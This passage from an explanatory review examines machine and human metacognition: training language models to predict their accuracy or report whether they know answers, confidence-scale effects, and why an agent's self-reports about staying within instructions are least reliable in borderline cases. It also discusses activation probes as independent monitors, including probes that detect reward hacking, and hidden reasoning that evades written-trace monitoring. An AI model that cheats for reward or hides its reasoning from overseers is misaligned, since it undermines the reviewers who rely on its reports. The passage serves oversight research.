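where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the rating converted to a probability (0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1). A person who is right 75% of the time and always gives the top rating averages 0.75. If she lowers every rating by one step she averages 0.81, although she has learned nothing about which of her answers are right.

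Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured the M-ratio. The trained group improved its score relative to the control group, partly by changing its general level of confidence and partly through higher metacognitive efficiency. The improvement carried over to a memory test and to a type of image that participants had not trained on. This is good evidence that training can improve human self-monitoring. The size of the gain in efficiency is less certain, because the trained group's confidence had shifted, and a change in confidence criteria can alter the M-ratio when a person's evidence does not follow a bell curve.

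Transfer from vision to memory is plausible because *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that people's efficiency is partly common to different tasks and partly specific to each.

Feedback can also correct a particular error. Maniscalco and colleagues found that people's confidence in some answers became less informative as the evidence got stronger. According to *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, this pattern almost disappeared when participants received feedback on their accuracy and confidence. This suggests that the error reflects a habit, or at least a flexible way of reading the evidence, more than a fixed limit.

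*Think twice* (Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto, 2023) found that simply asking people to reassess their first confidence rating improved their metacognition. But improvement is often partial. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, average underconfidence fell from 14.5 points to 6.3 over the experiment, and participants were still significantly underconfident at the end, whether or not they had received feedback.

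### What models learn when they learn to predict their accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict how much probability they would give to the right option in multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models did not answer the questions during this training. The test questions came from topics outside the training set, so models trained on surgery and pharmacology, for instance, had to predict their accuracy in ophthalmology.

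Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), and after training the correlation was 0.73. Some of this improvement may not be due to training, because the untrained models wrote a percentage in words, whereas the later figure comes from a readout that converts the trained model's activations directly into a number.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. One candidate was accuracy, and the other was the consistency of the model's answers, which they define as

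1 − H / log₂(k)

where k is the number of options and H is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the probabilities p that the model gives them. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. An invented model that has to name capital cities shows how consistency can mislead.

| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
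| Capital of France | Paris 97%, three others 1% each | 97% | 0.88 |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Astana 40%, three others 30%, 20% and 10% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and two others 1% each | 1% | 0.88 |

If this model bases its confidence on consistency, that confidence will rightly be low for its answer about Kazakhstan, but as high for Sydney as for Paris. Asking it again won't expose the mistake, since it would answer Sydney 97 times in a hundred.

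On unfamiliar topics, the trained models behaved much like this. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was often highly confident on questions where its accuracy was close to zero, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. On questions where its accuracy was moderate, its predictions were only slightly too low.

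Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The test questions involved multiplying a number by a single digit, and the training set had included closely related problems. Here Qwen's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Over 38,581 test questions, the further a question's meaning was from the training questions, the more closely confidence resembled consistency (a correlation of 0.49).

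The models also learned to track consistency early in training. In science and medicine, they learned to track accuracy later, and only on the questions they had trained on. Yax and colleagues compare this accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from a record of the model's successes and failures. Consistency, however, is a property of the model's own state, which may be why the models can track it on new topics. A readout placed halfway through the network still tracked consistency but lost most of the accuracy tracking, so the consistency signal did not come only from the final scores for each option.

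Training helps at the edge of competence, and the improvement generalises. A model that is undecided between options can learn to report that it is. The remaining errors lie further beyond the model's competence, where it reliably picks the same wrong answer, like the students who solved every card puzzle by the wrong rule. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect such errors in itself, since a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. They add that people's confidence in what they perceive also seems to follow their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

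This explanation fits the view that evidence sets the limit, although the evidence here is misleading rather than just weak. It applies to a model that can rely only on its immediate answer. Yax and colleagues used small models that could not reason before answering. A model that can look things up may discover that Australia's capital is Canberra. Their training also left the adapted networks unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to run the original model alongside them.

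### Training models to say whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler kind of self-report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model a trivia question. In a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its answer, they asked it to say yes or no to whether it knew the answer.

Park and colleagues' method makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, tests every copy, and moves the original towards the changes that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one point if its "yes" or "no" about whether it knew the answer matched the result. The point for right answers was necessary. When they rewarded only the match, at the same settings, the model started answering "I don't know" to every question, which made its denials of knowledge perfectly accurate.

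The measure of self-knowledge is d', calculated from the share of right answers for which the model had said "yes" and the same share for wrong answers. The table gives this score and the share of "yes" reports that were mistaken.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Wrong after "yes", before | Wrong after "yes", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 54% | 30% |
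| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 33% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 52% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 39% | 30% |

Without this training, three much larger models from 2025 scored 0.94 (GPT-5.2), 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash). These scores are not enough to show that the small models now judge themselves as well as the larger ones do, because Barrett, Dienes and Seth showed that this kind of score changes with the criterion for saying "yes". The larger models also answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% to 61% for the trained ones.

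Park and colleagues also recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and calculated the chance that it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. This measure does not depend on a single criterion. Training raised that chance from 0.67 to 0.75 in the smallest Qwen model, from 0.60 to 0.75 in the middle one and from 0.68 to 0.75 in the largest.

These figures help show how much of the improvement came from better information and how much from better reporting of it. If the probabilities follow bell curves of equal spread on some underlying scale, a chance of 0.67 corresponds to a score of about 0.63. The smallest model's answers had scored only 0.20 before training, so they left out much of the information in its probabilities. Park and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no answer can depend on tiny fluctuations when the two words are almost equally likely. More than half of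 the smallest model's improvement could therefore come from answers that better reflected information it already had.

That explanation does not work for the other two Qwen models, whose answers had already scored about as well as their probabilities allowed (0.29 against 0.36, and 0.64 against 0.65). Their signal must have become more informative. They also became better at trivia, with the 3B model going from 36% to 51% correct, which may account for some of the change. Better answers cannot explain the smallest model's gain, because its accuracy fell by one percentage point.

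The training carried over to questions from other sources. On one of them, FreebaseQA, the smallest model's score rose from 0.30 to 1.12. Gains in other languages were smaller, such as a rise from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese. Park and colleagues also taught this model facts about invented events, then trained its self-reports on real trivia alone. Its score on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model could not have learned from its original training text which of these facts it was likely to know, so the self-report training must have improved something more general than familiarity with a topic.

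An existing method of training for calibration cut the average gap between the 3B model's confidence and its accuracy from 73 percentage points to 2, but raised its self-knowledge score only from 0.29 to 0.41. Checking calibration alone would therefore make the problem seem almost gone.

All five models ended up with scores between 0.89 and 1.02, and roughly three in ten of their "yes" reports were still wrong. The scores might be similar because of a limit on what small models can tell about their own answers, or only because of a limit of the method. Measuring the remaining errors separately for questions where a model's answers vary and questions where it is consistently wrong would help decide between these explanations.

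### How the question affects the report

Part of the weakness may come from the form of the question, which is easier to change than the model. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. No model gave more than 28 different ratings, and each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

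With a rating this common, a user can't tell an answer the model is sure of from one it only leans towards. Changing the scale did not spread the ratings out. On a scale from 60 to 100, they crowded towards the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and more than half of every model's ratings were still multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers on that scale are. A preference for round numbers seems to influence the ratings a good deal.

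Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. All six models, and a seventh they added, got higher M-ratios on it than on the usual scale. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But Dai and Wang calculate d' from the confidence ratings instead of from the choice between two answers, so these are not standard M-ratios. Cacioli withdrew his early figures because of a similar mistake.

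These calculations also treat a rating as high if it lies above 90% or 95% of the scale, so changing the scale changes which ratings qualify. With the 90% cut-off, only 5 counts as high on a scale from 0 to 5, while both 19 and 20 do on a scale from 0 to 20. The shorter scale's advantage could partly come from this difference. The crowding on round numbers is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on these calculations.

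Asking a model to compare two answers avoids the need for a scale or a criterion. Suppose a model's internal sureness averages 1 for its right answers and 0 for its wrong ones, with a spread of 1 in each group. If it outputs "I know this" only when its sureness exceeds 3, it will do so for about 2% of its right answers and 0.1% of its wrong ones, and a user will conclude that it can hardly tell them apart. If the user instead presents one right and one wrong answer and asks which is more likely to be correct, the model will choose the right one 76% of the time, whatever its threshold for claiming knowledge.

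Psychologists use the same approach with people. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, observers made one judgement about the centre of their view and another about the edge, then chose the one they trusted more. The researchers compared how much contrast observers needed to be right 75% of the time on the judgements they chose and on those they didn't. Llama 3.1 8B had failed a yes-or-no test, but a similar change of question showed that it could tell strong injections from weak ones.

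Comparisons, like the Elo ratings of the code models, rank answers without showing whether even the best one is reliable. They also reveal only evidence the model already has. If the model were equally confident in right and wrong answers, it would choose correctly half the time, however the question was worded.

### Easy tests and hard uses

A test can also make self-reports look better than they will be in use. Suppose that a company's AI agent reports after each task whether it stayed within its instructions. Its report is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If one test case in ten is borderline, the test score is

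0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

A human reviewer at the company first reads the log of what the agent did, and mostly asks for its report when the log is inconclusive. Eight in ten of the cases she asks about are borderline, so the reports she receives are right

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

of the time. The agent is the same in both situations. By consulting it only when she is in doubt, the reviewer has selected the cases where it is least reliable, and a developer who quotes the test score will lead her to trust it too much.

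The mix of cases can also lead a developer to choose the wrong kind of training. Suppose one kind raises accuracy on clear cases to 99%, while another raises accuracy on borderline cases to 70%.

| Version of the agent | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Test score | Reports the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| Improved on clear cases | 99% | 60% | 95.1% | 67.8% |
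| Improved on borderline cases | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 75.0% |

The test favours the second version, but the reviewer would be much better off with the third. Developers can avoid this by reporting accuracy on borderline cases separately, if they can identify those cases without relying on the model's own hesitation. They could use the strength of the injection for planted states, and how often the model answers correctly over many attempts for factual questions.

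Training has the same problem. In tests by Yax and colleagues, models tracked their accuracy best on questions close to the training set, but people are likely to want a confidence rating most on questions that nobody thought to include. A test drawn from the same source as the training questions would not show that the models track their accuracy less well on other questions.

### Readings of internal activity

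A model's self-report is least dependable where the reviewer most wants it, so she could also use evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says. For some states, such evidence is already more reliable. Ferrara's simple classifiers detected altered activations in models whose own reports were no better than chance.

Interest in these methods has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations.

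One such technique uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that the startup built to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. Much of the improvement came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. Readings of this kind have noise of their own, and a probe with a yes-or-no output needs a criterion just as the model does. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't understand their effectiveness and limits well.

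An imperfect probe reading can still be useful if its errors are independent of those in the model's self-report. Suppose that in borderline cases the self-report is right 60% of the time, the probe is right 75% of the time, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. If their errors are independent, the two will agree in 55% of cases and be right in 82% of those. When they disagree, the probe will be right 67% of the time. The reviewer should therefore always accept the probe's answer and use its disagreements with the self-report to identify cases that need a closer look.

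Agreement between the probe and the agent is weaker evidence that they are right if their errors overlap. If the probe were wrong only in cases where the agent was also wrong, they would agree in 85% of cases, but be right in only 71% of those. Overlap is likely where both respond to the same ambiguous activity, or where the probe detects something unusual without identifying it, as some models seem to do with injected concepts.

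A developer could train the model's reports to match the probe. The reports might well improve, but they would also take on the probe's mistakes, and the reviewer would lose her independent check.
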